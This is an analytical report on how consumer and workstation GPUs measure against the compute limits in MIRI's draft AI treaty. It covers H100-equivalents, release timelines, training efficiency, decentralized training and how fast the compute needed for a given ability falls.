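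NVIDIA has confirmed none of this, and the rumors have contradicted each other within days. One leaker had earlier predicted a release in the second half of 2027, and *New rumor suggests GeForce RTX 60 Series and RTX Rubin release date* (Andreadis, 2026) reported a claim on September 14 that NVIDIA was on track for the first half of 2027. The 2028 reports are later, come from two leakers, and fit the other evidence better. TechSpot notes that NVIDIA may have had improved versions of its current cards ready in July and held them back because the memory was too expensive. The memory maker SK Hynix expects the shortage to get worse in 2027 and last until 2030, although the head of computer maker Acer is more hopeful.

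Supplies of the current flagship, the RTX 5090, are tight too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* relayed a report that NVIDIA had stopped making the card in favor of data-center and professional products. Jeff Fisher, who runs NVIDIA's gaming business, denied this in October, acknowledging that supply was constrained but saying that the company would keep shipping the card (Lilly, 2026, *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?*). TechSpot found it at $7,000 to $9,000 in September, so the November price of $6,599 may mark some relief.

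The rumor about RTX 5090 production matters for any limit tied to the best consumer device. According to the rumor, a 24-gigabyte version of the RTX 5080 could become the new flagship. If the RTX 5090 had been discontinued and the rule counted only cards still on sale, the best consumer card's TPP would have dropped from 6,704 to about 3,600. A limit set at 37.8 times that card's TPP would have fallen from 16 H100-equivalents to 8.6 because of a memory chip shortage unrelated to safety. Drafters of such a rule have to decide whether the limit can go down.

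How much the delay moves the dates depends on whether chips improve by the calendar or by the generation. If the 2.8-year pace holds by the calendar, a card released in autumn 2028 would be about 2.4 times as fast as the RTX 5090 and would just match the H100, so the delay would cost a few months. That would need a gain slightly larger than the RTX 4090's, which came with a change of process. If instead each generation brings the average gain of the last two, 72%, and later ones return to 26-month intervals, the sequence looks like this:

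| Release of flagship card | H100-equivalents per card | Cards to exceed 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (RTX 5090) | 0.42 | 38 |
| Autumn 2028 | 0.73 | 23 |
| Late 2030 | 1.25 | 13 |
| Early 2033 | 2.1 | 8 |
| Early 2035 | 3.7 | 5 |
| Spring 2037 | 6.3 | 3 |
| Mid-2039 | 10.8 | 2 |
| Late 2041 | 18.5 | 1 |

By this estimate, a gaming card matches one H100 in late 2030 instead of mid-2028, a PC with four cards passes 16 H100-equivalents in 2037 instead of 2034, and a single card does so in 2041 instead of 2039. The generation-by-generation estimate seems the better guide to the first date, because NVIDIA currently has little reason to hurry and strong reason to put its best silicon in data centers. A fair range for the first gaming card to match an H100 is 2028 to 2031.

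The slowdown delays what people can buy, but it is little evidence of what manufacturers can make. If demand from AI companies fell, factories would have spare capacity and NVIDIA might pursue sales to gamers again. The pause also isn't total. TechSpot reports that an AMD chip meant to compete with the RTX 5080 is still due in 2027, though a card in that class would be well short of the RTX 5090 and would not raise the highest performance available to consumers.

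### Laptops

The laptop RTX 5090 is less powerful than the desktop card of the same name. HMC Tech lists the laptop version with 10,496 cores on the GB203 chip, which is also used in the desktop RTX 5080. NVIDIA lists more than twice as many cores for the desktop RTX 5090. The laptop version has 0.23 H100-equivalents, a little over half the desktop card's figure.

It also comes in several speeds under one name, because each laptop maker decides how much power the chip gets. HMC Tech lists a 95-watt version with a peak clock of 2,115 megahertz and a 150-watt version with a peak of 2,715. The 64-times shortcut gives TPPs of about 2,840 and 3,650. If officials go by the highest speed the manufacturer claims for the product, a thin laptop with the 95-watt version counts as 28% faster than it is.

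Laptop GPUs are closer to the US per-chip threshold than to any limit in MIRI's draft. The fastest would need a 32% higher TPP to pass the threshold of 4,800. TPP rose by an average of 37% per generation from the RTX 3080 to the 4080 and 5080, so the next generation of gaming laptops would probably pass the threshold by a small margin.

Laptop chips would need 2.1 doublings of TPP from 3,650 to match a whole H100. That would happen around 2035 at the pace of the RTX 5080's line, or in early 2031 at the flagship's pace. The earlier date is hard to believe because laptops have less room for extra power than desktops. The 150-watt version already gets 24 units of TPP per watt, which on paper is better than the H100. At that efficiency, an H100-equivalent laptop chip would need about 650 watts, which no laptop battery or cooling system could handle. Laptop makers would have to wait for chips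 roughly four times as efficient.

Laptops can reach the aggregate limit in large numbers, because the draft counts chips in the same place as one set. It takes 54 laptops with the RTX 5090 to exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, and 70 to exceed the speed limit of 16 H100-equivalents. An animation studio that gave one to each of its 60 artists would exceed the memory limit but, with 14 H100-equivalents, stay under the speed limit.

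To carry Microsoft's "Copilot+" label, a Windows laptop must have an AI processor that does at least 40 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits, that is a TPP of 320, or 0.02 H100-equivalents. It takes 792 of these processors to exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and a large office building holds more than that. The processors also fit the draft's definition of an AI chip, a chip designed primarily for AI, better than gaming cards do. Governments would want a minimum performance below which a chip doesn't count, and the draft's technical body would have to set it.

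### Workstations and small desktops

Professional workstations are slightly closer to the limits than gaming PCs. Two RTX PRO 6000 cards have a combined TPP of about 16,000, just over one H100-equivalent, so a workstation with two of them would already meet the draft's threshold for monitoring sales if officials apply it to each purchase. A workstation with four has about two H100-equivalents. If performance doubles every 2.8 years, the pace for flagship cards, four of their successors would reach 16 H100-equivalents in about 2033, only months before four gaming cards.

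Workstation cards reach the memory limit before the computing limit. A small visual-effects company with four workstations, each holding four RTX PRO 6000s, has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, which is already over the limit. Its computing power is 8 H100-equivalents, half of what the draft would allow. MIRI's team did not mean to cover this kind of business, but the company would have to put its machines under monitoring, split them between separate places or go back to gaming cards with a third of the memory.

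Desktops with unified memory have been growing fastest on this measure. Apple's largest Mac Studio had 128 gigabytes in 2022, 192 in 2023 and 512 in 2025, doubling every 18 months. At that pace, a single desktop would have over 1,280 gigabytes in 2027. The memory shortage makes that date doubtful, since AI companies will now pay a great deal for a terabyte of memory. But even at half that pace, one Mac could cross the memory limit in 2029, about when a gaming card first equals an H100. The same Mac's speed would be far below any limit. Apple has been adding dedicated matrix units to its graphics processors since the M5 chip of October 2025, so later models will score higher than the 900 in the table, though from a very low base.

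The DGX Station's processor is the Blackwell Ultra chip itself, so such workstations will follow the pace of data-center chips, not that of gaming cards. At the 1.43-year doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit speed, they would go from 2.5 H100-equivalents in 2025 to 16 in about 2029, a decade before the most optimistic date for a gaming card. This assumes that NVIDIA keeps selling its newest chips in desk-side machines, which it has no obligation to do. The price would keep most individuals away, but a university department or a small company could order one and go over the limit with a single purchase.

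## How useful consumer GPUs are for training

Every card count and date so far is based on H100-equivalents, with 2.36 RTX 5090s counted as one H100. In a training run, those cards usually do less work than the H100 would, because TPP doesn't measure most of what slows a real run. The shortfall depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of cards used together.

### Memory

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For every weight, a standard setup keeps in memory:

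- a 16-bit working copy (2 bytes);
- a 16-bit gradient, which is the correction that the backward pass has worked out (2 bytes);
- a 32-bit master copy (4 bytes);
- two 32-bit running averages of past gradients (8 bytes).

At 16 bytes per weight, 2 billion weights fill an RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory and 5 billion fill an H100's 80 gigabytes, leaving no room for intermediate results.

Software can work around a GPU's limited memory by keeping much of the training state in the computer's main memory and fetching it as needed. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes a program that does this and also recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. It can train a model with 7 billion weights on an RTX 5060 Ti with 16 gigabytes of memory, if the computer has about 54 gigabytes of main memory free. The card still reached 70% of its usable peak speed.

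Larger models take much longer to train on a single consumer GPU. *MegaTrain* (2026) reports training a model with 14 billion weights on one RTX 3090 at 30 trillion FLOP/s, or 21% of the card's peak. A common rule of thumb is to train on at least 20 tokens per weight, which for this model takes 2.4 × 10^22 operations. At the reported speed, the card would need 25 years.

### Memory bandwidth

A single RTX 5090 has much less memory bandwidth than an H100, but enough RTX 5090s to match the H100's computing performance have 26% more bandwidth in total.

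Small desktops with unified memory fall well short of their peak performance. Schultheis and Alistarh measured NVIDIA's DGX Spark at 28% of its peak on a model with half a billion weights and 47% on one with 7 billion. The RTX 5060 Ti reached 70% of its peak on both.

### Links between cards

NVIDIA's driver stops gaming cards in one computer from exchanging data directly over PCIe, so each transfer goes through main memory. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model from scratch on a cluster of RTX 5090s at Tsinghua University. In that cluster, one card could send data to another at 31.5 gigabytes per second with the standard driver and 56 with a modified one.

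All-reduce speed matters more. This operation sums the gradients from all the cards and gives each card the total. Across 24 cards in three servers, it ran at 8.9 gigabytes per second with the standard setup and 19.9 with the modified one, while H100 servers reach hundreds.

Better communication software recovers part of the speed that consumer GPUs lose because they can't exchange data directly. Schultheis and Alistarh replaced NVIDIA's communication routines with their own on a machine with four RTX 4090s, which raised the speed on a model with 14 billion weights from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second. The same change gained only 4% on four L40S cards, which are professional models that can exchange data directly.

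### Half-speed arithmetic

The largest loss, which TPP doesn't reflect, comes from how gaming cards handle the running total in a multiply-accumulate. If the total has only 16 bits, rounding errors build up over thousands of additions, so training software normally keeps it at 32. NVIDIA's data-center chips do this at full speed, but its gaming cards do it at half speed, a limit that Luo and colleagues call artificial.

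For training, then, the RTX 5090 does 209.5 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 419 at 8, half of the dense figures in its specifications. An H100's worth of these cards has:

- 2.36 × 419 = 989 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits, against 1,979 for the H100.

NVIDIA's restriction halves the cards' computing power for training, even before counting time spent waiting for data. It doesn't lower their TPP, which is calculated from the highest advertised dense rate. If NVIDIA lifted the restriction, the cards would train up to twice as fast, but their measured performance under any of the limits would stay the same.

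Training at lower precision could also reverse the comparison. The halving doesn't apply at 4 bits, where Luo and colleagues list the RTX 5090 at 1,676 trillion FLOP/s, and the H100 has no 4-bit hardware. If developers learn to train mostly at 4 bits, 2.36 RTX 5090s would do about 3,960 trillion FLOP/s, twice the H100's 8-bit speed. There are already signs of this shift. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), on the latest round of the industry's standard training test, NVIDIA names its 4-bit format among the reasons for its results.

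Older gaming cards go the other way. The RTX 30 series can't train at 8 bits, so its owners are stuck at 16.

### Power and failures

At full load, 38 RTX 5090s draw almost twice as much power as 16 H100s. Together, the 5090s do half as much usable arithmetic per second, so each operation takes nearly four times as much energy.

Consumer GPUs can still be economical for training. Luo and colleagues estimate that an RTX 5090 costs $0.31 an hour, including electricity, compared with $4.00 to rent an H200, and conclude that a dollar buys 2.7 times as much training arithmetic on the gaming card. The comparison somewhat favors the RTX 5090 because it uses the cost of owning that card but the price of renting an H200, which includes the provider's profit.

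Data-center chips have power problems too. Schultheis and Alistarh found that L40S cards reached only 27% to 34% of their peak 8-bit performance, apparently because heat or power limits slowed them down. There is little good data on how often gaming cards fail in long runs. Luo and colleagues say only that people generally expect data-center GPUs to be more stable, and their own run was short, at 17.6 days.

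### A worked example

Suppose someone wants to train a model with 8 billion weights and has either 16 H100s in two servers or 38 RTX 5090s in five computers. The two clusters have equal TPP and nearly the same total memory, 1,280 gigabytes and 1,216.

The training state takes 16 bytes for each of the model's 8 billion parameters, or 128 gigabytes. Each H100 can hold all the working weights and gradients (32 gigabytes) plus a sixteenth of the rest (6 gigabytes), which leaves 42 gigabytes for intermediate results. On an RTX 5090, the working weights and gradients alone would fill the card, so the cards have to work in 19 pairs, with half of the model's layers on each card. Each card then holds 18.5 gigabytes of training state and has 13.5 gigabytes left.

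In one training step, the cluster processes a batch of text and updates the weights. With a batch of one million tokens, a step takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 million = 4.8 × 10^16 operations. Luo and colleagues did 72% of their arithmetic at 8 bits and the rest at 16. At that mix, the usable peak is 327 trillion FLOP/s for an RTX 5090 and 1,546 trillion for an H100. Their cards reached 73% of that peak, and the example assumes both chips do the same.

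After each step, the chips exchange about 32 gigabytes of gradients and updated weights. The RTX 5090s do this at the two all-reduce speeds that Luo and colleagues measured. The H100 servers usually have one 400-gigabit network port per chip, which gives each server about 400 gigabytes per second. Within each pair of RTX 5090s, passing intermediate results from one half of the model to the other takes about 0.03 seconds, which is short enough to ignore.

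| | 16 H100s | 38 RTX 5090s, modified driver | 38 RTX 5090s, standard driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation per step | 2.7 s | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Communication per step | 0.1 s | 1.6 s | 3.6 s |
| Total | 2.7 s | 6.9 s | 8.9 s |
| Work done, relative to the H100s | 100% | 40% | 31% |

Larger batches make the gaming cards much more useful. With the batch Luo and colleagues used, about 6.3 million tokens per step, the calculation takes six times as long and the communication takes no longer, so the gaming cards do 45% to 48% of the H100s' work. Good software can also run some of the communication during the calculation. But the gaming cards' peak arithmetic speed is still half that of the H100s, so they can do at most about 50% of the H100s' work unless the H100s run further below their peak than the gaming cards do.

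A larger model leaves less memory free on each GPU. At 70 billion weights, the training state takes 1,120 gigabytes, which leaves 10 gigabytes free on each H100 and 2.5 on each RTX 5090.

### Measured speeds

H100s often run well below their peak speed. According to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of training spread over several sites, Meta's 16,000 H100s reached 38% to 43% of peak while training Llama 3. The table compares such figures with published runs on gaming cards. Its last column multiplies each card's speed by the number of cards that make up one H100-equivalent.

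| Chips | What they trained | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Speed per H100-equivalent (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 RTX 5090s (Luo and colleagues) | language model, 2 billion weights | 238 | 562 |
| 96 RTX 5090s (Luo and colleagues) | the same model, later phase | 192 | 453 |
| 1 RTX 4090 (Schultheis and Alistarh) | language model, 7 billion weights | about 185 | about 555 |
| 4 RTX 4090s (Schultheis and Alistarh) | language model, 32 billion weights | about 163 | about 490 |
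| 1 RTX 3090 (*MegaTrain*) | language model, 14 billion weights | 30 | 210 |
| 16,000 H100s (Meta) | Llama 3, up to 405 billion weights | 376 to 425 | 376 to 425 |

Per H100-equivalent, the best gaming clusters beat Meta's H100s, but the comparison favors the gaming cards. They did most of their arithmetic at 8 bits, while Meta's percentages appear to refer to the H100's 16-bit peak. Meta also had to coordinate 16,000 chips on a far larger model. A fairer comparison is with MIRI's assumption of 8-bit training at half of peak speed, or 990 trillion FLOP/s for an H100. The first four rows reach between 46% and 57% of that.

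Consumer GPUs are at even less of a disadvantage when a smaller job runs on a single card. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes a text-to-image model trained from scratch on one RTX 4090 in 149 hours, for about $49. The card ran at 51% of its usable 16-bit peak. It was also almost twice as fast as an A40, an older data-center card with twice the memory. The job needed only 15 gigabytes, so the A40's extra memory didn't help.

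Luo and colleagues' project is the most relevant to the draft treaty. It took about 1.7 × 10^22 operations, above the 10^22 at which Scher and colleagues' draft would start monitoring. The first 10 days used 24 cards, or 10 H100-equivalents, which is within the draft's hardware limit. The rest used 96, which is far above it. At the 24-card speed, 37 RTX 5090s could have done the whole run in about three weeks without exceeding the limit. The team puts the compute cost at about $6,900, excluding failed attempts, data preparation and salaries. The resulting model comes close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model Alibaba released in 2024, so it was far from dangerous.

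At the same speed, 38 cards would take 13 days to reach 10^22 operations, 128 days to reach 10^23, and 3.5 years to reach 10^24, the threshold at which the draft bans new models. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take a little over half as long.

### Benchmarks and academic comparisons

MLPerf Training, which MLCommons runs, measures how long a machine takes to train a given model to a given quality. Very few entrants use gaming cards, so the benchmark provides little evidence about them. In the 2024 round, six RTX 4090s finished an image-recognition test about 37% faster than six of AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA MLPerf Training V4.0 is Out and Very Boring* called this the one easy comparison in the round, since entrants submitted results for only about two of the nine tests on average.

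xpu.pub's *Mario Kart with Llamas* reports that both gaming cards appeared again in 2025. MLCommons (2025) listed 20 entrants, including TinyCorp, which builds AI computers out of gaming cards. By June 2026 TinyCorp was submitting results from AMD's data-center chips instead. The system closest to a gaming machine in that round came from TTA, a Korean testing body, which trained an 8-billion-weight model on eight Blackwell cards. The cards had 96 gigabytes of memory each and were connected only by PCIe, which fits NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000.

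University researchers have made more direct comparisons, and the results are far apart. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of what academic budgets can train, a machine with eight RTX 3090s needed 30 days for a language model with 1 billion weights, and one with eight H100s needed four. In H100-equivalents:

- RTX 3090s: 8 × 30 days × 0.144 = 34.5 H100-equivalent days.
- H100s: 8 × 4 days = 32.

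The gaming cards lost only 7%, most likely because such a small model leaves most of an H100 idle but fits easily on an RTX 3090.

*Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) found the opposite for a model with 7 billion weights. It compared a machine with eight RTX 4090s to one with eight A800s, the Chinese-market version of an older data-center chip. Although the RTX 4090 has a 6% higher TPP, the RTX 4090 machine fine-tuned the model at only 20% of the A800 machine's speed with ordinary software. This fell to 8% with a method that spreads the weights over all the cards, so that each has to fetch most of the model over the links.

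That result is from 2023, and later software is much better at avoiding slow links. In Schultheis and Alistarh's tests, four RTX 4090s ran at 78% to 81% of the speed of four L40S cards on models of 7 to 32 billion weights. But someone who buys gaming cards and uses whatever software is readily available could easily get a result closer to the 2023 one.

### Fine-tuning

One or two gaming cards are most useful for fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a small amount of new text. A common shortcut, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Storing the frozen weights at 4 bits each shrinks a model with 7 billion weights to 3.5 gigabytes. The smaller size matters because common gaming cards have only 6 to 12 gigabytes of memory, as *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) notes.

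Better cards can retrain all the weights. At the speed Schultheis and Alistarh measured, one RTX 4090 gets through 100 million tokens with a 7-billion-weight model in six and a half hours. They tested the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after fine-tuning at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 6% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 14% | 83% |

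The second row makes the training look more effective than it was. Qwen2.5 already got 84% right when the prompt included five solved examples, so fine-tuning mostly taught it to solve problems without them. Llama 2 clearly improved, from 13.5% with examples before fine-tuning to about 37% after.

Fine-tuning on a single card has no delays from waiting for other cards, but the arithmetic still runs at half speed, so by these measurements the card also does about 55% of the work that MIRI assumes for an H100.

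### Reinforcement learning and running models

In reinforcement learning, most of the computation goes into generating answers for the model to learn from. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that this suits scattered machines because each can generate answers with a slightly old copy of the model, often two to five updates behind, while a central group of chips trains on the answers that have come back. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Together, those machines used four times as much computing power as the chips doing the training.

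Memory bandwidth usually limits generation, where an H100's worth of gaming cards has the advantage if the model fits in memory. A model that takes up 30 gigabytes leaves an RTX 5090 almost no room to serve many users at once.

Measurements of running models are weak and mixed. In a single test, Hivenet, a company that rents out gaming cards, recorded 3,802 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 and 3,748 on an A100, and called the difference too small to prove anything. The RTX 5090's TPP is a third higher than the A100's, so it delivered about three quarters of the speed its TPP implies. The RTX 4090 reached only 738 tokens per second. The 2023 study also found that its A800 machine ran models much faster than the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090. The RTX 3090 was slightly faster than the RTX 4090, which has more than twice its TPP, so computing speed was clearly not what limited those cards.

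### Training over the internet

A group of people could also pool their cards. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several distant sites, from decentralized training, in which a community contributes the machines and there is no central owner. People often use the same name for both.

Slow home internet connections are the obstacle to pooling consumer GPUs for training. Epoch AI estimates a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, and calculates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size the ordinary way over such connections would take 5,000 years. The main remedy is DiLoCo, in which each participant trains a full copy of the model alone for many steps, up to about 500, before everyone averages their changes. Participants can also reduce the amount of data they send. *Streaming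 DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) adds a way to send changes while the next steps run. In its simulations, chips stayed almost fully busy at 4 gigabits per second, whereas ordinary training needed 1,000.

Three public runs show how far this has got:

| Run | Chips | Weights | Tokens | Approximate operations | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | up to 112 H100s | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 83% to 96% |
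| Covenant-72B (2026) | about 160 Blackwells | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 48 A100s | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 82% |

All three used data-center chips.

INTELLECT-1's training spanned three continents, and Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that each site trained alone for about 38 minutes at a time. Its H100s reached 36% to 41% of their peak, about the same as the H100s Meta ran on its own. The model performed poorly, scoring 32.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 41.7% for the smaller 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

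Those scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own training run, which anyone could join, produced a much better model. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the weights, each rounded to 2 bits. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, though it trailed on several other tests. According to *ImportAI 449*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, users would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024.

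Each participant needed at least eight Blackwell chips because it had to hold the entire model. Eight of these chips equal 20 H100-equivalents, so every participant alone exceeded the draft treaty's limit of 16.

Orion-100B instead split one model into 16 parts so that each participant needed only one chip. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that training ran about 65% as fast as it would have with all the chips in one building. The run stopped after two days, after processing about a thousandth as much text as the other two, so it shows that the method works mechanically but doesn't show how good the resulting model would be. Its developers list gaming cards as a later stage. At the run's speed of 9,000 tokens per second, training on a trillion tokens would take three and a half years.

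Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs in late 2025 used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest ordinary ones. The decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI thinks the decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. A 30-fold increase would bring them to the size of Folding@home, a volunteer computing project that at its peak could have done 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is 20 times the draft treaty's ceiling. Even so, Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralized runs to catch up with the frontier this decade.

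The method also becomes less efficient as participants are added. Going from one participant to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computing by a third, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates a sixfold loss at 10,000 participants. Ten thousand homes with one RTX 5090 each, at the speed Luo and colleagues measured, would do 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 4 × 10^17 after that loss. In principle that reaches 10^24 operations in a month. But a model small enough to fit on each card would have only a few billion weights, and training it on enough text to require that many operations would be a poor use of the computing.

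### The size of the discount

An H100's worth of gaming cards probably does between a third and 55% of an H100's work when training a model of up to about 10 billion weights from scratch, if the cards are in one place and the software is well tuned. At that rate, the 37 RTX 5090s that the draft treaty permits would do the training work of five to nine H100s. With ordinary software or much larger models, the share is more likely a tenth to a third. For fine-tuning on a single card, it stays near half, and generating answers for reinforcement learning may lose little or no performance.

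This most strongly supports the case for measuring more than computing speed, since most of the gap comes from slow links and half-speed arithmetic, which TPP doesn't count. A rule based on cards' actual 16-bit training speed would rate the RTX 5090 at 0.21 H100-equivalents and allow 75 RTX 5090s.

The discount gives less support to people who want the limit to rise with hardware. A two- to threefold discount would be offset by about three to four years of progress in gaming cards, or by 8 to 12 months of better training methods at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite. It also does little to ease MIRI's worry about further training of published models, because gaming cards lose least in reinforcement learning, a common method for such training.

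## How fast the computing needed for a given ability falls

Gaming cards lose half or more of their rated computing power in training, but better training methods can make up that loss within months. The best gaming card has become about 28% faster each year since 2020, while the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has probably fallen several-fold a year.

Researchers describe this fall with "effective compute", the operations a run uses multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some earlier date. A hardware limit caps only the operations, so the same 16 H100-equivalents allow more effective compute each year. Estimates of the yearly growth range from about twofold to about 60-fold.

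### How researchers estimate the rate

MIRI's team chose its thresholds using a threefold yearly rate from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. The study covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Two analyses from December 2025 use newer models and find higher rates.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then assumed that

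ability = k × ln(training operations) + b

where k measures how much ability extra computing buys and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k they needed models of different sizes that share a recipe. Only three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, offered enough data, and they gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from computing alone, a developer would have to use x times as many operations:

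- 0.168 × ln(x) = 0.297
- x = e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9, or about sixfold a year.

This figure depends heavily on those 12 Llama models. The first two generations give rates of fivefold and fourfold, while the third gives 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues can't explain why. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

The second analysis, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), uses a simpler method. For each of 13 levels on an index that averages ten tests, the analyst selected the models that had reached that level with less computing than any before them, then used the slope of a line through those models to estimate how fast the requirement fell. It fell 57-fold a year by a weighted average of the slopes and 16-fold by the median.

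Each line has between two and eight models on it. One level gives a fall of 30,000-fold a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of computing, reached it first and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Training methods did not improve that much in a week. The method also tends to select errors, since any model whose computing is underestimated will set the trend. An early version gave 200-fold for that reason.

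A critic commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the result depended on two wasteful models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. The analyst removed both and found an average annual fall of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. For the following year, the analyst expected a 20-fold fall, with a range of 2 to 200, and the critic expected about 13-fold, while warning that developers increasingly tune models to the tests.

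The analysis measures catch-up, or how quickly others can reproduce an existing model's ability. Catch-up is usually faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers know that the ability is possible and can train on the earlier model's output. It is the relevant rate for a limit on small clusters if the danger is an ability that already exists. It is less useful for predicting when a small cluster could produce an ability that no model has yet.

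### What the gains consist of

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later review by Ho for Epoch AI, found estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He doubts that new algorithms alone can explain that rate. At 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar.

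Better data, including text written by stronger models, probably explains part of the fall. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the computing used to train the original.

The rest may come from methods that help more in larger runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP, the experimenters estimated that methods had improved only 2.23-fold a year.

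That figure deserves more weight here than its low value suggests, because a small cluster can finish a run of 10^23 operations. But the experiments stopped at 10^18, and they left out better data and post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. A 2.23-fold figure is probably too low for a small group that can copy from existing models.

### Anthropic's disclosure

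In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and said that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research.

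McCandlish gave no yearly rate. But if the largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as outsiders estimated, Anthropic advanced the frontier with less than a fifth of that. This is consistent with the computing needed falling roughly fivefold a year, provided that outsiders' estimates of those runs were more accurate than their estimates for Claude, which were too high.

Anthropic supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for California's AI law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 to regulators.

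Another response is to measure the model instead of the computing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal that laboratories agree on common limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text. Better algorithms would not loosen such a limit. But loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in post-training, and an inspector can't read it from a chip's datasheet.

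### What each rate does to a limit of 16

To keep a limit of 16 H100-equivalents equally strict, officials would have to cut it as methods improve:

limit after t years = 16 / (yearly rate)^t

If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents drops to 16 / 36 = 0.44 after two years, about one RTX 5090. If it falls threefold a year, the limit drops to 16 / 9 = 1.8 over the same period, about four RTX 5090s.

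| Yearly rate | Basis | Limit after 1 year | Limit after 2 years | Time until the limit equals one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | experiments on model design | 7.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 years |
| 3-fold | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.7 | 0.44 | 2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.6 | 0.16 | 19 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.0 | 0.06 | 16 months |
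| 57-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 0.28 | 0.005 | 11 months |

Even at the slowest rate, the limit falls to a single gaming card within five years, which is lower than anyone on MIRI's team proposes.

The table also shows that the dispute over a limit of 16 or 64 chips is about a fairly short delay. The limits differ by a factor of four, and better methods close that gap in nine months if they cut the computing needed sixfold a year, or in 15 months if they cut it threefold. Lowering the limit from 16 to 8 adds less than five months at the sixfold rate.

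Future rates may also be faster than past ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets an outside assessment of Anthropic as showing that AI has already doubled the company's pace of progress. If methods improve twice as fast, two years of gains arrive in one, so a sixfold annual gain becomes 36-fold. A limit of 16 RTX 5090s would then have to fall to one within a year.

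### What one gaming card can run

Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models that fit on one RTX 5090 matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared them on four measures:

- GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions;
- MMLU-Pro, a broad exam;
- the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests;
- LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote.

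LG's EXAONE 4.0, for example, has 32 billion weights and fits on the card at 4 bits per weight. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, whose weights were not public, had scored 75% seven months earlier.

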